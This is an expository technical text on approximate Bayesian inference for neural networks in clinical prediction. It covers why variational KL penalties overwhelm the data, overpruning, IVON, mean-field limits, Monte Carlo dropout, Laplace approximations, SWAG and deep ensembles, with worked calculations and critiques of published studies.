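With the default Gaussian prior, the Bayesian network was no better than an ordinary one, and it got worse as it got wider. The mixture prior fixed this, but its settings matter. Blundell and colleagues tried standard deviations between 0.0003 and 0.0025 for the narrow component, while Valdenegro-Toro gives a default of 0.1, at least 40 times as wide. Learning the prior's settings during training made the results worse, because the prior quickly adapted to the poor initial weights and then held the network near them.

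### Why the penalty overwhelms the data

For one weight with a standard normal prior, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2\right)$$

With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, this comes to ½(0.25 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61), or about 1.93 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Almost all of it comes from narrowing the bell curve's standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, and the mean contributes only 0.125.

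The divergences of independent weights add up. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has about 25 million weights, so at 1.93 nats each, their total divergence is about 48 million nats. Suppose the training set is the 35,126 labelled retinal photographs of a public diabetic retinopathy collection, and the task is to detect the disease. A network that always predicts a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats per photograph, or about 24,000 in total. Perfect predictions would therefore reduce the loss by about 24,000 nats, which is about 1/2,000 of the total divergence.

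The objective is much better if most weights stay at the prior, where they add nothing to the KL divergence. Dividing 24,000 nats equally among 25 million weights gives each about 0.001 nats, enough to reduce a standard deviation from 1 to 0.97. A network with this much noise in every weight can't learn much, so it underfits, predicting poorly even for the patients in its training set.

A standard normal prior is too wide for a network of this size, but the KL divergence remains large even with a narrower one. With a prior standard deviation of 0.05, a weight with a posterior mean of 0.05 and standard deviation of 0.02 contributes about 1 nat, and the total is about 25 million nats.

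Variational training tends to prune whole hidden units. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a network with 50 hidden units to predict Boston house prices from 13 inputs. In 39 of the units, the output weight became tightly concentrated around zero and all the incoming weights returned to the prior. An active unit has 14 weights, each adding 1.93 nats to the KL divergence from the prior, for a total of about 27 nats. Centering the output weight at zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds about 4 nats, and the 13 incoming weights then add nothing because they can return to the prior without affecting the prediction. The training objective therefore favors pruning any unit that improves the fit by less than about 23 nats.

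Trippe and Turner also generated data from a known network and started training at its true weights. The units still collapsed, though less so with more data, so poor optimisation does not explain the result. Blundell and colleagues had presented a similar finding as an advantage, because they could delete 95% of a network's weights and raise its error on MNIST only from 1.24% to 1.29%. Trippe and Turner regard the collapse as a defect because, with little data, a Bayesian network should be unsure about most of its output weights, but it instead becomes confident that they are zero.

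Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that as a network gets wider, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior, whatever the data. The proof covers regression with activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. It does not cover the ReLU activations used in most image networks, and networks with these activations can underfit while their predictions still depend on the data. The bounds are too loose to give useful numbers for networks of ordinary width. Still, the theorem helps explain why mean-field training has done poorly on intensive-care records and retinal photographs.

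### Shrinking the divergence term

Practitioners often multiply the divergence by a factor below 1. Some of this scaling only matches the divergence to the way the loss is computed. If the software averages the loss over patients, the developer must also divide the divergence by $n$, as in the code in Chang's *Bayesian Neural Networks: Essentials*. When training uses batches, the batches' shares of the divergence must sum to 1 across a full pass through the data. Blundell and colleagues gave about half to the first batch, a quarter to the second and so on, so that the prior dominated early in each pass and the data later.

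Scaling the divergence down further than this changes the model. A factor of 0.1 has the same effect as counting every patient ten times, and balancing the two sides in the retinal example would take a factor of about 1/2,000. A smaller factor also narrows the posterior. For a weight that the data largely determine, the standard deviation falls with the square root of the factor, so a factor of 0.01 makes the bell curve ten times narrower.

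Shrinking the divergence usually improves accuracy, and Coker and colleagues suggest that it may compensate for the excessive penalty. But the spread then depends on a factor the developer chose. The developer should choose that factor by cross-entropy on patients outside the training set and report it with the results. Otherwise a clinician can't tell whether a narrow range reflects plentiful data or a small factor.

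Function-space methods use the divergence to compare the network's predictions with those of the prior at a chosen set of inputs. The penalty therefore no longer adds up over millions of weights, and a unit that doesn't affect the predictions doesn't reduce it. But someone must choose the inputs, and the calculation becomes intractable for inputs with many dimensions, such as scans.

### Reducing the noise in the gradient

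In the simplest version of Bayes by Backprop, every patient in a batch shares the same random weights. In a batch of 128 patients, an unusually large draw for one weight distorts all 128 patients' gradients in the same direction, so averaging over the batch does not remove the error.

Local reparameterisation, which Kingma and colleagues proposed in 2015, draws the noise separately for each patient with little extra computation. Each unit adds up its inputs multiplied by their weights. If the weights are independent and normally distributed, the sum is also normally distributed, with mean $\sum_i x_i \mu_i$ and variance $\sum_i x_i^2 \sigma_i^2$, where $x_i$ is an input and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of its weight. The program can therefore draw each unit's sum once per patient instead of drawing every weight. For inputs of 2 and 1, weight means of 0.5 and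 −0.3, and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, the sum has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.28. In the convolutional layers of image networks, the same weights apply at many positions, so drawing the sums separately ignores the correlation between them.

Flipout (Wen et al., 2018) avoids that problem. The program draws one set of noise for the batch, then randomly flips the signs of its rows and columns for each patient. Because a bell curve is symmetric around its mean, each patient's weights still follow the right distribution. The flips also make the errors from different patients uncorrelated, so they largely cancel out.

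The radial approximate posterior, which Chang also describes, tackles noise that grows with the size of a layer. Like draws from a Gaussian prior, draws from the approximate posterior land in a thin shell. In a layer of a million weights, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, a typical draw is 100 units from the mean. The radial version divides the noise vector by its length and multiplies it by a single normal draw $r$:

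$$w = \mu + \sigma \odot \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert \epsilon \rVert}\, r$$

In the same layer, a typical draw now lies within about 0.1 of the mean, and the gradient is much less noisy. However, each weight's actual standard deviation is now $\sigma$ divided by the square root of the number of weights, or 0.0001, so the two methods' $\sigma$ values are not comparable.

### IVON

Bayes by Backprop learns each standard deviation by gradient steps, although its best value depends only on the prior and the curvature of the loss. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, use this relation in an optimiser called Improved Variational Online Newton, or IVON. It keeps a running estimate $h$ of the curvature of the average loss and sets

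$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda (h + \delta)}}$$

where $\delta$ is the weight decay and $\lambda$ is normally the number of training examples. The estimate comes from multiplying the gradient by $\epsilon/\sigma$, which takes one extra multiplication per weight. Chance can make this product negative, so the update includes a correction that keeps $h$ positive. IVON then divides each mean's gradient by $h + \delta$, which produces larger steps where the loss is flat. An earlier method needed a separate gradient for every training example, which roughly doubled the cost of training. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), which uses IVON to study how models learn from examples in their input, puts its cost level with that of Adam, the standard optimiser.

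Shen and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer network. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and lower is better.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Cross-entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.9 | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1 | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| IVON | 92.7 | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Five ordinary networks, averaged | 93.6 | 0.198 | 0.014 |
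| Five IVON networks, averaged | 94.4 | 0.179 | 0.029 |

IVON beat Bayes by Backprop on all three measures, so the older algorithm's poor results don't show that variational inference itself works poorly. Averaging five ordinary networks gave better accuracy and cross-entropy than one IVON network, but took five training runs. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, IVON raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.6% to 77.5% and cut its calibration error from 0.038 to 0.022.

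Clinical data sets are a harder test for IVON than its image benchmarks. By the same arithmetic, perfect predictions on ImageNet would save about 8 million nats, some 340 times as much as on the retinal photographs. The least favourable of the benchmarks is probably CIFAR-100, where an 11-million-weight network learned from 50,000 photographs in 100 classes. The penalty there is about 90 times what the data can offset, yet IVON still narrowly beat ordinary training (75.1% against 74.5%). That is encouraging, but the ratio for the retinal photographs is much higher, at about 2,000.

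It also matters in hospitals that IVON works poorly with batch normalisation. Most clinical developers fine-tune a trained network on a small data set, and Shen and colleagues depart from the usual $\lambda$ in their own fine-tuning of this kind, so the spread again depends on a setting that someone has to choose.

### What independent weights cannot represent

All these methods usually rely on the mean-field approximation:

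$$q(w) = \prod_j \mathcal{N}(w_j \mid \mu_j, \sigma_j^2)$$

Suppose a risk model has two inputs, creatinine and urea, both markers of kidney function, and that they rise and fall together in every training patient. The data then determine the sum of the two weights but not how the effect divides between them. If the data fix the sum to within 0.1 and each weight has a standard normal prior, the weights have posterior standard deviations of about 0.7 and a strong negative correlation. The best mean-field approximation can't represent the correlation, so it gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. For a new patient unlike any in the training data, with creatinine one unit above average and urea one unit below, the model's output has a standard deviation of 1.4 under the true posterior, but the approximation understates it as 0.14.

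Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved a related limit for mean-field networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If two inputs lie on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it, the output variance at any point on the line closer to the origin than both can't exceed the sum of the variances at the two inputs. Suppose age is centred near fifty, and a network trained on patients in their twenties and eighties has a standard deviation of 0.1 for each group. Its standard deviation for a patient of fifty can then be at most 0.14, even if it was trained on no one of that age. The limit follows from giving the weights independent Gaussian distributions, so a better optimiser or prior can't remove it. On a small artificial data set with two clusters, accurate sampling of the posterior gave much more uncertainty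 between the clusters than at them, while the mean-field network was equally confident in both places. Foong and colleagues proved a similar limit for dropout, which some researchers also treat as variational inference.

### Whether depth compensates

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argue that the problem with assuming independent weights largely disappears in deeper networks. If several layers were purely linear, their weights could be combined into a single matrix. The entries of that matrix could be correlated even if the weights were independent, because each entry would depend on many of the same weights. Three layers of weights are enough to allow a correlation between any two entries. They also prove that a wide enough mean-field network with two hidden layers can match essentially any posterior distribution over predictions.

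Their experiments also support this. They sampled the posteriors of small networks with about 1,000 weights each and measured how much information was lost by treating the weights as independent. The loss was large for shallow networks and fell rapidly with depth. On ImageNet, mean-field approximations were about as accurate as approximations that allow correlations between weights.

The ImageNet results look less reassuring on calibration. When one approximation method was tested with and without correlations between weights, the version without them had about twice the calibration error in both networks (0.046 against 0.020, and 0.057 against 0.028). Farquhar and colleagues call this marginally worse, but calibration is much of the reason to use a Bayesian network for clinical classification.

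Foong and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues agree that a deep mean-field network can represent the right uncertainty, and Foong and colleagues proved a version of this. The two groups disagree about whether training finds it. In Foong and colleagues' two-cluster example, mean-field networks were often ten times too confident between the clusters, and adding layers didn't help. Even when training started from an approximation with the right uncertainty, improving the objective removed it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that training will find a good approximation. But *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) gives an example in which a three-layer mean-field network became more uncertain between groups of data, though not as uncertain as accurate sampling would suggest. Shen and colleagues show a similar example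 for IVON.

Foong and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty helps in choosing which examples to label next. Each model started with five labelled examples from a ship-engine data set and added the 50 it was most uncertain about. The mean-field network with one hidden layer had a final error of 0.94, compared with 0.15 when it chose examples at random. With four hidden layers, the error was 0.31 using uncertainty and 0.32 at random, so the added depth stopped the uncertainty from being harmful but didn't make it useful. Choosing by uncertainty did help when inference was close to exact in a very wide network with one hidden layer, where it cut the error from 0.12 to 0.04. A developer who needs a classifier to flag patients who fall between familiar groups should test for that directly, because good benchmark scores don't show that it can.

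The alternative to depth is a richer family of distributions. Multiplicative normalising flows multiply the means of groups of weights by shared random factors, so the weights vary together. *Enhancing Diagnostic in 3D COVID-19 Pneumonia CT-scans through Explainable Uncertainty Bayesian Quantification* (Liscano Fierro and Hortúa, 2025) compares this method with flipout and ordinary reparameterisation on lung scans from Moscow hospitals. The flows did best of the three, but only matched the 96% accuracy of an ordinary network. The ranking is uncertain because the test set had about 85 scans, so each scan changes accuracy by more than a percentage point. The Bayesian network also missed pneumonia in one mildly affected scan, where it put the probability of pneumonia between 0.001 and 0.15. Liscano Fierro and Hortúa treat the width of this range as a useful warning, but the whole range is well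 below their decision threshold of 0.4.

### Classifying tumours from gene expression

Joshi and Dhar (2022), in *EpICC*, used Bayes by Backprop to train a classifier that identifies which of 31 types of cancer a tumour belongs to from the activity of its genes. They used 10,013 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. They used the training samples to select 103 genes, whose activity was the input to a network with hidden layers of 250 and 95 units. Every weight had a standard normal prior, and each prediction averaged the network's outputs over 500 samples of the weights.

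This network has about 52,000 weights, so at 1.93 nats each the penalty is about 100,000 nats. Assigning equal probability to all 31 types gives a loss of 3.43 nats per tumour, or about 27,500 over the training set. The penalty is about 4 times this loss, a far lower ratio than for the retinal network, which may be why training worked with an unmodified prior.

The Bayesian network classified 93.7% of the test tumours correctly, compared with 93.4% for an ordinary network and 92.8% for logistic regression. The gain over the ordinary network is about five tumours out of 2,000. The potential benefit therefore lies in the uncertainty, which Joshi and Dhar measured as the variance of the predicted class's probability across the 500 samples. When they discarded every prediction with a variance above the average for correct training predictions, accuracy on the remaining tumours rose to 97.7%,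 but this left about 40% of the tumours unclassified.

They then proposed an "uncertainty correction" that reached 97.8% without discarding any. For each cancer type, it fits a straight line relating the log odds of the average prediction to the standard deviation, and uses the slope to adjust the probabilities. This result needs more support because the article doesn't state which samples they used to fit the lines. If they grouped test samples by their true cancer type, the correction would have used the labels it was supposed to help predict. The printed formula also adjusts the probability by the variance, whereas the fitted line uses log odds and the standard deviation.

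In an external test on 50 breast tumours from South Korea, the Bayesian and ordinary networks each classified 90% correctly, and the correction raised the Bayesian network's accuracy to 100%. But all the tumours were breast cancers, so the test could not measure whether the correction also made the network misclassify other cancers as breast cancer.

### Signs of failed training

Variational training can fail while the objective continues to improve, so a developer needs other checks:

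- The cross-entropy of the averaged predictions gets worse on the training patients. Trippe and Turner observed this as hidden units collapsed. Overfitting would make the test results worse but not the training results.
- Many hidden units have output weights fixed near zero and incoming weights that match the prior. Adding up the divergence for each unit's incoming weights makes this easy to spot.
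- A wider network does worse than a narrower one, as in the MNIST results with a Gaussian prior.
- Almost every patient receives a probability close to the overall frequency of the disease.
- The standard deviations have hardly moved from their starting values. Trippe and Turner started theirs at 0.0001, a common choice. If training stops too soon, the network is effectively an ordinary one, and its small spread says nothing about how much the data support a prediction.
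- The spread fails to grow where there are no data. A developer can leave one age group out of the training set, retrain the network and compare the spread for that group with the spread for the others.
- Wrong predictions have no more spread than correct ones. This can happen in one class even if the overall pattern looks right. In Joshi and Dhar's study, the network mistook almost half the rectal cancers for colon cancers, and its uncertainty was higher for the rectal cancers it got right than for those it got wrong.

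## Approximating the posterior with dropout, a Laplace fit or an ensemble

Unlike variational inference, which replaces the ordinary training objective, three other methods leave training almost unchanged. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units while the network makes predictions, the Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the trained weights, and a deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. Dropout is the easiest to add, but the spread of its predictions depends heavily on the dropout rate, which the developer usually picks. Ensembles have a better record on benchmarks but require several training runs.

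### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a guard against overfitting. At each training step, the program sets each unit in a layer to zero with a fixed probability, the dropout rate, and usually scales up the remaining units to compensate. Developers normally turn dropout off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. To classify a film, the program then

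1. draws a random mask that determines which units are off;
2. runs the film through the network and records the probabilities;
3. repeats this with new masks, perhaps 50 times;
4. reports the average and the spread.

Each mask produces one weight sample, because switching off a unit has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero. A network already trained with dropout needs no further training, and the passes can run in parallel. But many standard image networks lack dropout, so the developer has to add it and retrain. In some software, the quickest way to keep dropout on is to put the whole network in training mode, but this also makes batch normalisation depend on the other patients in the batch again. The developer can avoid this by switching on only the dropout layers.

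Gal and Ghahramani argue that ordinary dropout training is already a form of variational inference. Their approximate posterior takes a fixed weight matrix $M$ for each layer and sets random columns of it to zero:

$$W = M\,\mathrm{diag}(z_1, \dots, z_K), \qquad z_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } r \\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-r \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the dropout rate. Dropout training estimates the expected log-likelihood in the variational objective by drawing one random mask per patient at each step. For a Gaussian prior, the divergence term reduces approximately to weight decay on the entries of $M$. Minimising the usual dropout loss therefore also fits $q$ to a posterior. (The posterior in their proof belongs to a deep Gaussian process, a model that stacks random functions in layers.)

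The argument also shows which prior the developer has chosen. For a prior standard deviation $s$ and $n$ patients, the weight decay on the average loss is

$$\lambda = \frac{1-r}{2ns^2}$$

With 10,000 patients, a rate of 0.5 and a $\lambda$ of 0.0001, $s$ is 0.5. The approximation in the divergence term is substantial, however. A distribution made of isolated points has an infinite divergence from a bell curve, so the derivation has to treat each point as a very narrow bell curve.

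### Why the dropout rate fixes much of the spread

Suppose dropout acts on the units that feed the output, and unit $j$ contributes $c_j$ to a patient's score, the number that the network converts into a probability. The variance of the score is then

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\sum_j c_j^2$$

If 100 units contribute 0.03 each, the score is 3 and its standard deviation is 0.3 at a dropout rate of 0.5, or 0.1 at a rate of 0.1. If four units contribute 0.75 each, the score is still 3, but the standard deviations are 1.5 and 0.5. The spread depends on the dropout rate and on how many units contribute to the score. The number of similar patients in the training set can affect the spread only through the weights.

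Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved a related result in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If a developer copies every training case many times, the average loss, the best weights and the dropout distribution all stay the same. A true posterior would narrow, because Bayes' rule would treat each copy as further evidence. The lemma, which Osband and colleagues call "somewhat contrived", assumes a fixed weight decay. Under Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, weight decay should fall as $n$ grows, which would change the weights somewhat but not the dropout rate. For a weight that the data largely determine, four times as many patients should halve the posterior's standard deviation, but a fixed dropout rate does nothing to produce this narrowing.

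In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, medical imaging researchers Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue that MC dropout is essentially not Bayesian. They fitted a model with ten weights, for which dropout allows only 1,024 on-off combinations. None matched the model that had generated the data, so the approximate posterior assigned it zero probability. This objection is too broad, because it applies equally to any finite set of weight samples, including an ensemble.

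Le Folgoc and colleagues also make a more damaging point, that every sample is the same fitted set of weights with some entries set to zero. The approximation therefore has many separate peaks even when the true posterior has one, and its peaks can't move to match a true posterior with two. They suggest treating dropout as a different model, whose prior randomly switches weights off. Training never updates the switching probabilities, which would explain why the spread need not respond to data.

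*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) compares a dropout network with a Gaussian process and a small Bayesian network whose posterior was sampled. All three were fitted to curves with a gap in the middle of the training data. With 15, 50 or 150 training points, the Gaussian process and the sampled network became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The spread of the dropout network's predictions stayed nearly constant, and in places it was lower away from the data than near them. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the dropout network used ReLU units and the sampled network used tanh, and it covers only regression on artificial data. Still, the result agrees with the limit that Foong and colleagues proved for dropout in shallow networks.

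Gal and Ghahramani's own example is more favourable. They trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide from Hawaii and had them predict well past the last measurement. The ordinary network predicted an absurd value with high confidence. With dropout left on, the value was still absurd, but the spread was wide. The choice of unit mattered here too. They plotted two standard deviations for the ReLU network and eight for the tanh network to make its band visible. ReLU outputs can keep growing away from the data, while tanh outputs level off, so the wide band may reflect the type of unit more than the lack of data.

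### Learning the rate from data

According to *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020), developers often choose the rate, number and position of dropout layers by trial and error or fix them in advance. A thorough search takes a lot of compute because each combination needs its own training run, and four candidate rates in each of five layers give 1,024 combinations.

In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) learn the dropout rate along with the weights. They agree that a fixed rate distorts the uncertainty, because the network can then reduce the spread of its predictions only by shrinking the weights it needs to fit the data. Their objective includes a term, omitted from ordinary dropout, that pushes the rate towards 0.5, while the data push it down with an influence that grows with the number of patients.

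Gradient descent can't adjust the rate directly, because a unit is either on or off. Gal and colleagues replace the switch with a smooth one:

$$\tilde z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{r}{1-r} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $t$ is a small constant, and the program multiplies the unit's output by $1 - \tilde z$. With $r = 0.2$ and $t = 0.1$, a $u$ of 0.7 gives a $\tilde z$ of 0.005, which leaves the unit almost fully on, and a $u$ of 0.9 gives 0.9997, which turns it almost fully off. The loss now changes smoothly with $r$, so the program can compute its gradient with respect to $r$.

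They tested the method on noisy points from a straight line. As the training set grew from 10 points to 10,000, the epistemic uncertainty fell, and the learned rates dropped from nearly 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. This partly answers the claim that dropout can't respond to more data. By the variance formula above, the lower rates narrow the spread by at most half, but a thousand times as much data should narrow the posterior for a straight line about 32-fold. The rest of the reduction would have to come from the weights. Osband and colleagues add that the method doesn't guarantee how close it comes to exact inference. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* objects that a learned rate still describes a whole layer with one number, and that recalibrating the outputs afterwards can't repair the underlying approximation.

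Clinical papers continue to report good results with dropout. *Uncertainty-aware diabetic retinopathy detection using deep learning enhanced by Bayesian approaches* (Akram, Adnan and colleagues, 2025) reports 97.7% accuracy on retinal photographs with Monte Carlo dropout, against 94.2% with mean-field variational inference and 91.4% with an ordinary version of the same network, DenseNet-121. A six-point gain is a lot to credit to dropout, given that averaging five whole networks added less than two points in Shen and colleagues' photograph experiments. Akram and colleagues also cite earlier work in which an ordinary DenseNet-121 reached 97.3% on one of the two collections they combined, so their baseline may have been weak.

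### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation can start from a network that someone else has trained. Training with cross-entropy and weight decay ideally ends at a peak of the posterior. Close to a peak, the logarithm of the posterior falls away roughly like a parabola, and a distribution whose logarithm is a parabola is a bell curve. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, describe the procedure in three steps: find the best weights $w^*$ by ordinary training, measure how sharply the loss curves there, and use the result to make predictions. The approximate posterior is

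$$q(w) = \mathcal{N}(w^*, H^{-1})$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, summed over patients and including the prior's penalty.

For a single weight, a Laplace fit gives the same formula as Bayes by Backprop, $\sigma^2 = 1/(c + 1/s^2)$, except that $c$ is the curvature at one point instead of an average over the bell curve. In a model with one input and two possible diagnoses, each patient adds $p(1-p)x^2$ to $c$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $x$ is the input. With a standard normal prior and patients who all have an $x$ of 1 and a $p$ of 0.5, $\sigma$ is 0.063 for 1,000 patients and 0.020 for 10,000, so the bell curve narrows with more data, as it should.

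If an overfitted network gives every training patient a probability of 0.999 for the correct diagnosis, each patient adds only 0.001 to the curvature in the same formula. A thousand patients then give a $\sigma$ of 0.71, little narrower than the prior. The width of the prior therefore matters most when a network has nearly memorised its training set, which can easily happen with a few hundred scans.

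Developers often stop training early to prevent overfitting, and this leaves the weights short of the peak. In some directions the loss may then curve downwards, which would imply a negative variance. Most implementations avoid this with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix. For two diagnoses, its contribution from the data is

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\, g_i g_i^{\top}$$

where $g_i$ holds the change in patient $i$'s score per unit change in each weight. The prior adds $1/s^2$ to each diagonal entry. This rules out negative variances, but it doesn't move the centre of the bell curve to the peak.

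### Diagonal, Kronecker-factored and last-layer versions

The full matrix for ResNet-50's 25 million weights would have about 600 trillion entries and take up 2.5 petabytes, so developers have to simplify it.

The diagonal version keeps each weight's own curvature and discards the correlations between weights. It needs only one extra number per weight, but it repeats the mean-field error. In the earlier example of creatinine and urea, it would give a standard deviation of 0.14 instead of the correct 1.4. Daxberger and colleagues found that it did significantly worse than the Kronecker-factored version and advise against it.

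The Kronecker-factored version keeps the correlations within each layer but ignores those between layers. The gradient for a weight is the input to that weight multiplied by the gradient at the unit it feeds. The method assumes that these two quantities vary independently across patients, so it can build the layer's full matrix from one small matrix for the inputs and another for the outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 outputs, this cuts the number of entries from 250 billion to 1.25 million.

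The last-layer version fixes every weight except those in the output layer. In a ResNet-50 with a single output, that leaves 2,048 weights and a bias, so even the full matrix has only 4.2 million entries. Daxberger and colleagues found that this usually worked better than applying the approximation to all the weights of a trained network, because it caused less underfitting. They recommend combining the last-layer version with Kronecker factors by default.

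In Dusenberry and colleagues' intensive care study, a random output layer had the lowest precision-recall, which seems to conflict with that recommendation. But they trained the random layer by variational inference, so its noise affected everything the network learned, whereas a Laplace fit comes after training and leaves the learned weights unchanged. The limitation of a Laplace fit is that its variance depends on the features the earlier layers pass to the output layer. If those layers compute much the same features for a child's film as for an adult's, the two patients get much the same variance.

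### Correcting a score for its variance

For a new patient, the Laplace approximation gives the score its own bell curve, with the ordinary network's score $m$ as its mean and a variance of

$$v = g^{\top} \Sigma\, g$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the weights and $g$ is the patient's own gradient. This treats the score as a linear function of the weights, which is exactly true in the last-layer version. In the other versions it is a further approximation, but Daxberger and colleagues recommend it because drawing whole sets of weights can perform poorly with the Gauss-Newton matrix.

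The average probability has no exact formula, so developers usually use the probit approximation:

$$p \approx \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

A score of 3 with a variance of 0 gives a probability of 0.95. With a variance of 9, the correction divides the score by √(1 + 9π/8), or 2.13, which gives a corrected score of 1.41 and a probability of about 0.80. MacKay called this effect moderation.

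The correction never moves a probability across 0.5, so it can't change which of two diagnoses is more likely. It can change what happens to a patient if the decision threshold isn't 0.5. For example, a score of −3 gives a risk of 5% without the correction, and 20% with it if the variance is 9. A hospital that investigates patients whose risk is above 10% would send this patient home if it used the uncorrected risk, but would investigate if it used the corrected one.

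The formula gives only the averaged probability, so a developer who wants the spread must also keep $v$ or draw scores from the bell curve. With a mean of 3 and a variance of 9, about two-thirds of the scores drawn lie between 0 and 6, which correspond to probabilities of 0.50 and 0.998.

The Laplace correction divides the score by a larger number for patients with a larger variance, whereas temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate an ordinary network, divides every patient's score by the same number. The correction also limits how confident a network can become on extreme inputs. Far from the data, multiplying the input of a ReLU network by ten multiplies the score by roughly ten and the last-layer variance by roughly a hundred, so the corrected score levels off. If the score starts at 3 and the variance at 9, the probability never exceeds about 0.83, but if the variance starts at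 1, the limit is 0.99, which is too high for an image that looks nothing like a chest film.

The main setting to tune is the width of the prior. A developer can choose it on held-out patients or by maximising an estimate of the evidence:

$$p(D) \approx e^{-L(w^*)}\,(2\pi)^{d/2}\,(\det \Sigma)^{1/2}$$

where $L$ is the total loss and $d$ the number of random weights. The formula favours settings that fit the data without requiring very precise weights. It needs no held-out patients, which helps a hospital with few of them. The *Laplace Redux* software does these calculations for networks built in PyTorch, and *laplax* (2025) offers similar tools for JAX, another programming framework.

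*Laplace Redux* includes one medical test, on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals. Daxberger and colleagues added a last-layer Laplace fit to an existing tumour classifier and tested it on slides from hospitals inside and outside its training data. Across this and four non-medical data sets, the Laplace fit was much better calibrated than the ordinary network. It was about as well calibrated as ensembles and temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's confidence using a single number chosen on held-out data.

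### SWAG

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through during training. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) starts from a trained network and continues training with a large, constant step size, so the weights keep moving around a region of good solutions. SWAG records the average of each weight, the average of its square, and the most recent $K$ deviations from the average. The two averages give each weight's variance, and the deviations capture some of the correlations between weights.

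The theory that motivated SWAG assumes conditions that Maddox and colleagues found deep networks don't meet, but the fitted Gaussian matched the shape of the posterior well along the directions they examined. The Gaussian's width depends partly on the step size used in training, because smaller steps keep the weights closer together. Networks with batch normalisation need an extra pass through the training data for every weight sample, to recompute the averages that normalisation uses.

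### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks, five by default, on the same data. Each network starts from different random weights and is trained on the patients' data in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the unweighted average of the networks' probabilities, and the standard deviation of those probabilities measures their spread. The original method also trains on inputs altered slightly to raise the loss, but this step is optional.

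An older way to make models differ is to train each one on a random resample of the patients. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their ensembles worse. Drawing 500 times with replacement from 500 patients gives only about 316 different people, and neural networks already reach different solutions from different starting points. The starting points differ less in much clinical work, where every member begins from the same pretrained image network and only the new output layer starts at random, so the members may agree more than independently trained networks would.

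When an ensemble averages its members' predicted probabilities, its cross-entropy is never higher than the average of theirs. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, derives this from the shape of the loss. For example, if two networks give the correct diagnosis probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their losses are 0.11 and 1.20, with an average of 0.65. The averaged probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51. The ensemble often beats its best member too, but this isn't guaranteed.

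The table compares what a developer has to store for a ResNet-50 with one output, and what remains to be chosen.

| Method | Numbers stored (millions) | Main settings |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 25 | Rate and position of dropout layers |
| Laplace, last layer, full matrix | 29 | Width of the prior |
| Laplace, all weights, diagonal | 50 | Width of the prior |
| SWAG with 20 deviations | 550 | Step size, number of deviations |
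| Ensemble of five | 125 | Number of members |

An ensemble needs the least tuning, but five members give only a rough estimate of the spread in predictions. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a third. If a referral rule uses this estimate, whether some patients are sent to a clinician will depend on which five networks the developer happened to train.

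### Whether an ensemble is Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks. Bayesian averaging assumes that one set of weights is right. In their account, an ensemble instead combines models into a more capable one, which can help when no single set of weights is right.

Wilson and Izmailov disagree, pointing out that the members of a deep ensemble converge as data accumulate, just as samples from a posterior do. They regard the ensemble as an approximation to the Bayesian average, and often a better one than variational inference because its members come from several peaks of the posterior. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) explicitly describes the approximation as replacing the posterior with equally weighted points at several of its local peaks.

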